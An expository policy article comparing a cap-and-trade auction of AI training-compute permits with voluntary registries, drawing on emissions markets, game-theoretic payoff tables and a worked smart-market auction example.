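# Cap-and-trade for AI training compute: whether an auction of permits under a fixed total works better than a voluntary registry

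## A limit on training compute, tradable permits and voluntary registries

Under a proposed cap-and-trade system for AI training compute, one or more governments would fix the total computation that developers may use to train models in a given period. They would issue permits that add up to this total, and developers would buy and sell them. The design comes from environmental policy, where governments have used it for decades to limit emissions of sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide. A looser alternative is a voluntary registry, in which developers report what they train or promise some restraint, without a binding limit on the total.

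### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and training is the search for good values of the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. For a language model, a computer predicts the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real word, changes the parameters slightly so as to shrink the error, and goes on in this way through trillions of words. Nearly all of the work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with decimal fractions. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its developer spends on training it. A common rule of thumb for language models is

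training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule covers only the main stage of training, called pre-training. Developers then refine the model in further stages, and there is no agreed standard on whether to count those. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, most estimates leave them out, while the European Union's AI Act includes them.

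FLOP measure an amount of work, which the same article compares to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16,000 of them about ten weeks.

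A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that carries out such runs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that only a few companies could manage a frontier run, each only once or twice a year. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2026.

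A limit on training compute would not cover inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a trillionth of a large training run. But OpenAI was handling some 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at that rate comes to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP over a year, about as much as such a run.

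### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict those before training. A developer can estimate the training compute in FLOP beforehand, because it must decide how many chips to book and for how long, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the most advanced models need large amounts of compute, which cost millions of dollars, so a rule about large runs does not affect universities or small firms.

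Training compute and capability are linked, but only loosely. More compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. The same article gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Intervening at training is also more practical than intervening later. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a handful to run. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all of the best chips. Watching those data centres and factories is much easier than finding every small cluster that could run a copied model.

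Several laws already set thresholds for training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first, though President Trump later revoked the order, and the EU's AI Act also has one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties such as reporting or testing, but the laws do not limit how much compute it may use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

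### Cap-and-trade

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tonnes to 140. It could order each factory to cut 30 tonnes. Factory A can switch to a cleaner fuel for $20 per tonne cut. Factory B would have to rebuild its furnaces, at $80 per tonne cut. The order would cost A $600 and B $2,400, or $3,000 altogether.

Suppose the government instead gives each factory 70 tradable permits, each good for one tonne. B buys 30 of A's permits at $50 apiece. A cuts 60 tonnes for $1,200 and receives $1,500, so it gains $300, whereas the order would have cost it $600. B pays $1,500 and cuts nothing, which is $900 cheaper than rebuilding. The factories still emit 140 tonnes in total, but the cost of the cuts falls from $3,000 to $1,200.

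Any price between $20 and $80 would have left both factories better off. In real industries, each further tonne usually costs more to cut than the one before, so the cheaper firm does not do all of the cutting. Firms trade permits until the last tonne cut costs the same everywhere, and that cost is the price of a permit. No other division of the cuts would then reach the same total for less. The main attraction of the scheme is that the government never has to find out what a cut costs at either factory.

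The Canadian economist John Dales proposed tradable pollution permits in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). W. David Montgomery gave the idea its first formal treatment in 1972, proving that a competitive market in permits can reach a given environmental target at the lowest total cost, whichever firms hold the permits at the start. A market is competitive in this sense when no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, which is a natural assumption for thousands of factories but much less so for a few AI companies.

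The fixed total is usually called the cap, or aggregate limit, and the permits are called allowances in emissions law. *Marketable Permits*, from ACUS, the US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists fish catches and airport landing slots as other things a regulator could cap this way. The government can give the permits away or sell them. In the example, each factory received permits for 0.7 times its past emissions, a method called free allocation by history, or grandfathering. If the government had auctioned the 140 permits instead, the same factory would still have made the cuts, but the money paid for permits would have gone to the treasury.

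The largest trial of cap-and-trade for carbon began in the European Union in 2005. According to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, regulators issued too many permits at first, the price crashed and critics declared the scheme dead. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 per cent. Other policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, caused some of that fall.

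For AI, a permit would be the right to use a set amount of training compute in a set period. Suppose the limit for a year is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, divided into 5,000 permits of 10²⁴ FLOP each. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 1,000 permits, so five such runs would use up the supply. A sixth developer would have to outbid one of the five, buy permits from one of them later, or wait for the next year. Even a strict ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not limit the total in this way, because any number of developers could train up to that threshold without reducing the amount others were allowed to use.

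### Registries and registers

Developers commit to much less under a voluntary registry. Those that join might report the FLOP of each large training run, or promise to let outsiders test a model before release, but no law requires them to join. Because total compute isn't capped, one member's restraint doesn't stop its rivals, registered or not, from training more. Similar arrangements are common in AI. Christoph counts hundreds of companies that have signed voluntary safety commitments, and finds that their investment in safety remains largely discretionary.

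Under a mandatory register, the law decides who must register. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, for example, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive registrations and incident reports, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill's text, also from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trahan has since revised the bill. Such a register can show a government who is training what, but registered developers may still train as much as they like.

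A permit market includes a mandatory register, because an official has to compare the compute each developer used with the permits it holds. The market adds a fixed total and a price. Only a voluntary registry lets firms choose whether to join, and that choice causes its problems. Firms may wait for one another, join only when membership is a small burden, or hurry to sign up for an advantage over those who join later.

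### Proposals and the state of the law

Tradable permits for AI computation are a recent idea. In February 2026, Joel Christoph proposed that a regulator cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits. A month earlier, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi had proposed a scheme that covers only inference and aims to save energy and help smaller firms compete. "Plan A", a scenario that Larsen and colleagues published in 2026 and that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, applies permits to hardware instead. In it, countries cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, auction the permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

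Debate over limits on AI development widened in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They were particularly worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta…* OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides later put the number of signatures above 1,300.

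The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowing would need. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week later, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level, and offers several ways to do it, none of them a permit market. Nolan's report explains why companies would ask for this. Experts told her that companies want rules that hold all of them back at the same time, and a neutral party to verify it, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Firms that might join a voluntary registry can end up waiting for one another for the same reason.

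No government is known to have adopted a limit on total training compute as of early December 2026. The closest proposal in the US Congress is a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let a federal centre for AI standards require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on development inputs. Compute is one such input, so the draft could lead to compute limits for particular companies, but a shared total that companies divide among themselves would go further.

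International plans are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed them at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" in April. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists numerical thresholds for four of them. Those four would prohibit training above a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and some would also limit computing speed. None of the listed figures is a combined total for all developers.

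The politics have also been unfavourable. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The two governments did agree that month on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A joint limit on compute would demand far more of both countries than either agreement.

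Whether an auction of permits would work better than a voluntary registry depends on two questions. The first is whether a permit market would get firms and countries to join. Firms take part in emissions markets because the law compels them to, so the legal requirement alone may explain their participation, and no one can compel countries in the same way. The second is whether the market would control what its designers want to control. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but "Compute is not harm", as Christoph concedes. Two training runs of equal size can produce models of very different danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each FLOP.

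## Who joins a voluntary registry, and when

Voluntary registries can face four separate problems. Firms may wait to join, those that join may be the ones with little to lose, firms may rush to register, and membership may keep growing while total emissions, or total compute, do not fall. People easily confuse the first three because each looks like a failure to cooperate. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, rewarding early members shortens the wait but also encourages exaggerated claims.

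### Waiting for the others

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each decide whether to train less than they could. A developer that holds back loses 3 units, say in sales, but reduces a danger that all three share. That reduction is worth 2 units to each of them. One developer's restraint therefore produces 6 units of benefit, but that developer receives only 2 of them, less than the 3 it loses. If k of the other developers hold back, a developer gets 2(k + 1) − 3 by also holding back and 2k by not holding back.

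| Other developers that hold back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 4 |

In every row, a developer gets 1 unit more by carrying on, so all three carry on and get nothing, although each would get 3 if they all held back. That unit is the difference between what a developer gives up by holding back and its own share of the benefit. If its share were larger than what it gives up, a developer would hold back even if the others didn't.

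Companies in the table are a little less willing to hold back than companies say they are. The companies that Nolan's experts described would apparently accept restraint if they could be sure their rivals would too. A developer in the table would carry on even after both rivals had held back, because it gets 4 by carrying on and only 3 by joining them. Reassurance is enough for a company that is only afraid of holding back alone, but a company with the table's payoffs needs a penalty, or an agreement that collapses if it refuses to take part.

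Waiting is hard to document because a firm that stays out of a registry leaves no record of its reasons. Gans and Hintermann (2013), in *Market Effects of Voluntary Climate Action by Firms*, note that the United States was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases at the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for industrialised countries, and also the most prominent country to stay out. This fits the table, because Americans benefit from a more stable climate whoever pays for it, but a dislike of higher energy costs would explain it just as well. The AI companies' behaviour is similarly ambiguous, since endorsing "Pacing the Frontier" did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to slow down alone.

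### Members with little to lose

Much better evidence on selective joining comes from the Substitution provision of the US Acid Rain Program, the market in permits for sulphur dioxide. From 1995 the law required the 263 dirtiest large generating units at American power plants to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted. Most other units had until 2000. The provision let a power company bring in one of these later units early, usually only if it already owned or operated a unit the law covered. The added unit received allowances roughly equal to its 1988 emissions, and the company could sell any it did not need or use them at another plant.

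In *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Juan-Pablo Montero compared the 182 units that joined the programme with 438 that could have joined but did not. The joiners' emissions fell from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, before joining could have had any effect, while the other group's rose from 2.10 million to 2.51 million. Much of the decline occurred because railways cut their rates for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest, which led power plants there to switch to it.

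Montero then used a regression to estimate that the joiners would have emitted 1.079 million tons in 1995 if they had stayed out. They actually emitted 853,000 tons, so joining led them to cut about 226,000 (the 95 per cent interval runs from 74,000 to 378,000). But they had received allowances for 1.329 million tons, about 250,000 more than they would have emitted without joining, and other plants could use the extra allowances to avoid cuts of their own. The joiners' cuts also freed allowances, so they did not lower total emissions but shifted reductions to plants that could make them more cheaply. The clause therefore raised emissions by about 250,000 tons, some of them in later years because companies could save allowances.

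The clause still saved money. The plants that joined cut their emissions for about $55 a ton when an allowance cost $129, which saved $16.7 million, and their surplus allowances saved other plants another $32.3 million. Montero weighed these savings against the harm from the extra 250,000 tons, which he put at about $51 million, using $300 a ton and discounting by five years at 8 per cent. That leaves a net loss of about $2 million, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so the clause may have done slightly more good than harm. It certainly achieved much less than the number of plants that joined would suggest.

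Some units joined because they could cut emissions cheaply, and others to escape stricter limits on nitrogen oxides later, but surplus allowances were the strongest incentive. For an otherwise average coal-fired unit, a one-standard-deviation increase in its surplus raised the predicted chance of joining from 32 to 84 per cent. Montero attributes the size of the problem partly to cheap coal, which the regulators had not expected. He also cites a study by Arora and Cason that found no such free-riding in the 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, so selective joining is not inevitable.

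An AI registry that compared each member's compute with its past use or earlier plans would attract the same sort of member. A developer that had found a more efficient training method, and had already decided on a smaller run, could join and present the reduction as restraint. This would do less damage than in the sulphur market as long as members received nothing tradable, because nobody else could use the false saving to train more. It would still make the registry look more effective than it was.

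### Hurrying to stake a claim

Some registers instead attract far too many entries. Satellites that share a frequency and an orbital position interfere with one another, so a government must file a planned system with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, before launch. An early filing can keep others out of that part of the spectrum, even if the satellites have not been built.

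Tonga filed for 16 orbital slots in the 1980s, obtained nine and made millions of dollars by leasing them to foreign operators, according to The Conversation's *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching over one million satellites*. By 2002 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had a backlog of 1,200 satellite systems and was receiving 400 to 500 requests a year. In the ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002), Robert Jones, the director of its radio bureau, called the excess filing "completely economically rational".

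The Conversation article found that countries filed for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022, when only about 8,000 active ones were in orbit. One filing, through Rwanda, was for 337,320 satellites, though the chief executive of the company behind it spoke of "at least 30,000". In November 2025 the ITU's filing branch informally put the total at 1.8 million, according to *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a paper on satellites and radio astronomy. The next month a new Chinese research institute filed for another 203,000. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, a column for the news service PolicyTracker, notes that the institute applied for its two largest constellations a day before it was itself registered.

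Since 2019 the agency's rules have required operators to launch 10 per cent of a constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven. But the clock need not start until the first satellite is launched, which can be seven years after the filing. Hill points out that an applicant could therefore tie up spectrum for as long as 14 years. Some large filings are serious, as SpaceX showed by launching about 2,300 satellites in 2025, but nobody can tell for years which ones are.

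A paper satellite costs its owner very little. But where rights depend on past activity, firms must carry out that activity to earn them, which wastes real resources. Sylvia Brandt documents a case from the US mid-Atlantic clam fisheries in *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005). In the mid-1980s, regulators and the industry began to negotiate tradable catch quotas for surf clams. Everyone understood that each boat would receive its quota free, based on its past catches. Licences had been frozen since 1979, but some owners had idle licensed boats, which they now sent out to build up a catch record. The median number of active boats rose from 119 in 1980–84 to 138 in 1985–89. After the quotas took effect in 1990, it fell to 56.

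Brandt compared the surf clam fishery with a similar fishery for another clam, the ocean quahog, which got quotas at the same time but whose fishermen had not expected them. During the negotiations, productivity fell by 5.5 per cent in the surf clam fishery and 1.2 per cent in the quahog fishery. The comparison is imperfect because owners could move boats between the two fisheries, but the timing and the return of the idle boats make the difference hard to explain without the prospect of quotas. Brandt recommends a control date, preferably before negotiations start, after which catches no longer count towards a quota.

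The same advice applies to any plan to give out free compute permits according to past use. Once developers heard of such a plan, they could gain a larger share of the permits with each extra training run. The surf clam boats worked under an annual catch limit, so the rush raised the cost of fishing but left the total catch much the same. AI developers have no such limit, so a rush to build up a record would increase total compute while governments were still discussing how to restrain it. Selling the permits would remove the reward for a large past record, whatever its other effects on the incentive to join.

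### A longer list and the same total

From 1995 the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary greenhouse gas registry, usually called the 1605(b) programme after the section of the law that created it. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 utilities, manufacturers, mine operators and others had reported, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). They could choose which gases to report, and whether to report the whole company's emissions or the reductions from a single project.

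Electric utilities also had to give federal regulators detailed figures on the fuel they burned, which made it possible to check their claims. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that utilities reported to the registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell among the utilities that had not joined. In an earlier version of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had gone up, according to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*.

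Companies could do most of this without lying. For example, a utility that closed a plant emitting 1 million tons a year and opened another emitting 2 million could report the closure as a reduction of 1 million tons and leave out the new plant. Grist adds that a company could measure its emissions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years or a hypothetical baseline.

These figures do not mean that the registry caused emissions to rise. Kim and Lyon found that participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, which may have joined because they had a bad record to defend. They found no significant effect of membership on carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted for a given output. Some firms may also have joined in the hope of earning credits they could sell. In February 2002 President George W. Bush promised transferable credits to companies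 that could show real reductions, and the Department of Energy did not decide until 2005 that it had no authority to award them. This account comes from Lewis (2025), *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate regulation.

Loose reporting rules cannot be the whole explanation, because a much stricter voluntary scheme also had a doubtful effect. The Chicago Climate Exchange, which ran from 2003 to 2010, was a full cap-and-trade market that firms could choose to join. Members were legally bound to cut emissions below their 1998–2001 average, by 1 per cent a year until 2006 and by 6 per cent in total by 2010. Independent auditors checked the figures, and a member that missed its target had to buy allowances. Members' baseline emissions totalled about 700 million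 tons of carbon dioxide, a third as much as in the European market.

By the end, members had cut more than they had promised, and the price of an allowance was almost zero. Matisoff (2012), in *Privatizing Climate Change Policy*, matched members' power plants with similar plants whose owners had not joined, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Emissions at the members' plants fell relative to the others, at least when he included companies not listed on the stock market. But this was largely because the plants generated less electricity, and their carbon intensity rose. If other plants made up the missing electricity, some of the emissions moved to those plants.

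A compute registry could fail in the same ways. A developer might report one small, carefully supervised run and leave out several others, or it might report all its own training while a partner outside the registry trained more. A binding target for each member would prevent the first problem if the registry also required complete reports, but not the second, because non-members could still expand their training.

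### What AI companies did after signing

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about three quarters of the time and settled the rest with their colleagues.

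The average score was 53 per cent, and early signers did much better than late ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Apple scored 13.3 per cent. Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so a two-month head start can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the way the first group did business, which would make this a case of selective joining.

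That is plausible, but the scores cannot prove it. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, no better than several of the companies that signed in September. One exception is not enough to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a large frontier developer with a safety staff. There are also no scores from before July 2023 to show what signing changed.

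All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have had protections they did not disclose, for which Wang and colleagues gave no credit, and some of the companies largely do not develop models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. None of the eight commitments limited how much a company could train, so full compliance would have left total compute unchanged.

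The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, went further. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below intolerable levels. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and some signers missed the date.

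An outsider can check whether a framework exists, but not whether a company has kept the White House promise to work on "advancing privacy". However, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so it could follow its framework faithfully and still train everything it had planned to. There is little public evidence that the frameworks have reduced the amount of training. Christoph finds that safety investment remains largely discretionary, which suggests that leaving these decisions to companies is still a basic weakness.

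### Pledges that take effect together

Defenders of registries can reply that these schemes were cheap and taught firms to measure their emissions well enough to satisfy an auditor. A year's membership of the Chicago exchange cost between $1,000 and $35,000. Investors seem to have valued membership, since Gans and Hintermann found, using monthly share prices, that firms gained value after announcing that they would join. Members gained about twice as much, relative to similar firms, when the House of Representatives passed a bill for compulsory carbon trading, although the bill never became law. Firms appear to have joined partly to prepare for regulation, so a credible threat of a law may raise membership more than appeals to good citizenship.

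Even the 1605(b) registry left behind accounting rules that later policy could use. Lewis complains that they offered "a turnkey operating system for a future Congress" that wanted to award credits, but supporters of a compute limit might see that as an advantage. An AI registry could settle necessary questions, such as whether to count the training stages that follow pre-training, before any permits depended on the answer.

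Registries can also tackle waiting directly with a conditional pledge, which binds a developer only once a stated number of others have signed. Suppose a pledge takes effect only if A, B and C all sign. If A signs and either of the others refuses, nothing happens, and A gets 0 as before. If both of the others sign, A gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing can therefore never make A worse off, and no developer has to hold back before the others do. A can no longer get 4 by carrying on while both rivals hold back, because they do so only if A does too.

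This works only because the pledge needs every signature. If two were enough, the two signers would each get 1, which is better than nothing, but the developer that stayed out would get 4. Each developer would then wait again for the other two to sign.

Requiring everyone's signature gives each developer a veto. Suppose C would give up 7 units by holding back instead of 3, perhaps because it is about to overtake its rivals. C would then end up 1 unit worse off even if all three held back. It would therefore refuse to sign, and A and B would get nothing. A and B could make a pledge without C, but C might then train more to take advantage of it. If C's extra training cancelled half the benefit of their restraint, A and B would each gain 2 units but give up 3, leaving them worse off than with no pledge.

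The Kyoto Protocol had a condition of this kind. It took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The treaty could meet this threshold without the United States, but once the Americans had withdrawn it could not do so without Russia, which gave the Russian government considerable bargaining power until it ratified in 2004.

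Because there are so few frontier developers, a compute pledge could name every company that must sign. It would also have to deal with companies that reach the frontier after it takes effect, since they would not have signed. The condition protects a signer only until the pledge begins. After that, a developer that secretly keeps training gets a payoff of 4 while the others hold back, and they will notice only if someone can count the chips it is using.

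## How a central auction clears against a fixed limit

Developers don't have to agree to a compulsory limit, but somebody still has to decide who gets the permits. In the simplest kind of auction, the government accepts bids from highest to lowest until the permits run out. Climate auctions can require more complicated calculations, because greenhouse gases differ in how strongly and for how long they warm the planet. In 2021 the management scientist John Raffensperger proposed an auction that handles many gases and many future years at once. An auction of compute permits would use a simpler version of the same procedure.

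### An auction with a limit on warming

Most carbon markets limit the tonnes that companies emit, but Raffensperger's limits the temperature. A governing committee chooses how much warming to allow in each future period. A market manager sells permits to emit various gases and buys contracts to remove carbon from the air, for example by planting forests. A single auction can cover the next 150 years.

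Before bidding, a company registers with the manager, who checks that it can pay and may turn it away for past misconduct. The company then submits a bid listing what it wants to buy or sell, the period, a price and a maximum quantity. A buyer's price is the most it would pay for each unit, and a seller's price is the least it would accept. Bids are sealed, so only the manager and the bidder see them.

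At a time announced beforehand, the manager closes the bidding and runs a linear program, a calculation that maximizes one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Here it finds the most valuable combination of bids that keeps warming within the committee's limits. The manager then publishes a price for each activity in each period, which all successful bidders pay or receive.

In symbols, the program maximises

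Σ B(a, p, u) × q(a, p, u),

added up over all participants a, activities p and periods u. In every period t from Y to T, it must also satisfy

Σ W(p, 0, t) × I(p) + Σ W(p, u, t) × v(p, u) ≤ Cap(t).

The first sum in this constraint covers all activities, and the second covers all activities in all periods u from 0 to t.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | A participant in the auction |
| p | An activity, such as emitting methane or planting pine trees |
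| u | The period in which the activity takes place |
| t | A period in which the committee limits warming |
| B(a, p, u) | The participant's bid per unit, negative for an offer to sell removal |
| q(a, p, u) | The quantity that the program accepts from that bid |
| v(p, u) | The total accepted quantity of activity p in period u |
| I(p) | The quantity already in the atmosphere when the market opens |
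| W(p, u, t) | The change in temperature in period t from one unit of activity p in period u |
| Cap(t) | The warming that the committee allows in period t |
| Y and T | The first and last periods with a limit |

The first sum is the warming from gases already in the air, and the second is the effect of everything the manager has bought or sold. W is positive for emissions and negative for removal, so each removal contract makes room for more emissions. The program also limits each bidder to the maximum it asked for.

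Solving a linear program produces another set of numbers, called dual values or shadow prices. The dual value of a limit is the amount by which the total value of the accepted bids would rise if the limit were one unit looser. If ω(t) is the dual value of the warming limit in period t, the price of activity p in period u is

π(p, u) = Σ W(p, u, t) × ω(t),

added up over all the limited periods from u onwards. Suppose a tonne of some gas causes 2 units of warming in 2050 and 1 unit in 2060, and one more unit of allowed warming would be worth $5 in 2050 and $3 in 2060. A permit for that tonne then costs 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = $13. A company that cancels out the same warming by planting trees receives $13.

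At these prices, no participant would do better with a different quantity from the one the program allocates, a property that *Strict linear prices in non-convex European day-ahead electricity markets* (2012) sets out for electricity auctions. A buyer that bid more than the price gets everything it asked for, and a buyer that bid less gets nothing. A buyer that bid exactly the price may get only part of its order, but it is equally well off with any amount at that price. The result holds only if the program can accept part of a bid.

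Economists call this type of auction a smart market. *Smart Computer-Assisted Markets* (McCabe, Rassenti and Smith, 1991) described such auctions for gas pipelines and electricity grids. A buyer of gas for a city also needs space in the pipes that lead there, which other buyers want too. Ranking the bids by price would ignore this, so a central computer has to allocate the gas and the pipe space together. According to *Designing Smart Markets* (2010), management scientists use the term for markets that rely on optimisation.

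### Raffensperger's simulation

Raffensperger tested the design on artificial bids, which he based on published estimates of the cost of cutting nine greenhouse gases and of storing carbon in farmland and forests. He found the warming coefficients W by raising the emissions of each gas by 50 per cent in a climate model called Hector and recording the temperature change in each later year, up to 281 years ahead.

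He then simulated 81 auctions, all held in 2020. Each required the world to return to roughly its 1920 temperature, but the requirement took effect in a different year, from 2020 to 2100. No combination of bids could meet it before 2029. Even when the program accepted every offer of removal and allowed no emissions, the temperature rose by half a degree until 2024 and did not fall back to the target until mid-2028. For the later starting years, the program found solutions, typically in three or four minutes.

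In many of these solutions, emissions of many gases stayed above 90 per cent of their current level for long periods. The main cuts came in the years before the limit took effect. During those years the manager sold few permits and bought a lot of removal, because new forests need time to absorb carbon. Permit prices therefore started high and fell within a few decades.

The relative prices of the gases also changed. A permit for sulphur hexafluoride, a very powerful greenhouse gas, cost thousands of times as much as one for carbon dioxide, but the ratio fell by more than half between 2060 and 2105. Most carbon markets convert other gases into carbon dioxide at a fixed rate, and Raffensperger argues that a fixed rate must be wrong if the aim is to control temperature.

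His finding that the limit was binding only in the first year it applied is doubtful, because his results also include positive prices for emissions after that year. Under the pricing formula, an emission can have a positive price only if some later limit is binding.

Raffensperger calls the simulation "a cartoon". It allows companies to plant up to 25 million hectares of forest a year, about the area of the United Kingdom. It leaves out the carbon dioxide stored in the oceans, and the bidders never find cheaper ways to cut emissions. The 2021 version also mixed up tonnes of carbon and tonnes of carbon dioxide, although one tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Correction* (Raffensperger, 2024) fixed the units and added seaweed as a form of removal, which changed the prices, the temperature paths and the revenue. The dollar prices in the original are therefore out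 of date, and its other results are best read as illustrations. Still, if a computer can clear an auction of this size in minutes, clearing a much smaller one for AI compute would not be technically difficult.

### The same auction for compute

A limit on training compute needs much less machinery. Suppose bid j offers b(j) dollars per permit for up to Q(j) permits, and the government has L permits to sell. It chooses the accepted quantities q(j) to

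maximise Σ b(j) × q(j), subject to Σ q(j) ≤ L and 0 ≤ q(j) ≤ Q(j).

The coefficients W drop out because every permit counts equally towards the limit. With a single limit, ranking the bids gives the same answer as solving the optimization program, and the dual value of the limit is the clearing price.

For example, suppose a government sells 110 permits of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. Four developers each submit two bids, and they bid what the permits are worth to them. Each developer values its first batch of permits, perhaps for its main model, more than its second. The table ranks their bids by price.

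| Bid | Offer per permit ($ million) | Permits wanted | Permits won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B, first | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| C, first | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D, first | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| A, second | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| B, second | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C, second | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| D, second | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The four highest bids use up 100 permits, and A gets the last 10 with its second bid. The clearing price is $12 million. At $13 million the developers would want only 100 permits, and at $11 million they would want 120. One more permit would go to A, which values it at $12 million, so the dual value of the limit is also $12 million.

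A ends up with 50 permits, B with 30, C with 20 and D with 10. At $12 million per permit, they pay $600 million, $360 million, $240 million and $120 million, so the government raises $1,320 million. The permits are worth $2,620 million to the winners, who therefore gain $1,300 million between them. A gains $720 million of this because it values 40 of its permits at $30 million each.

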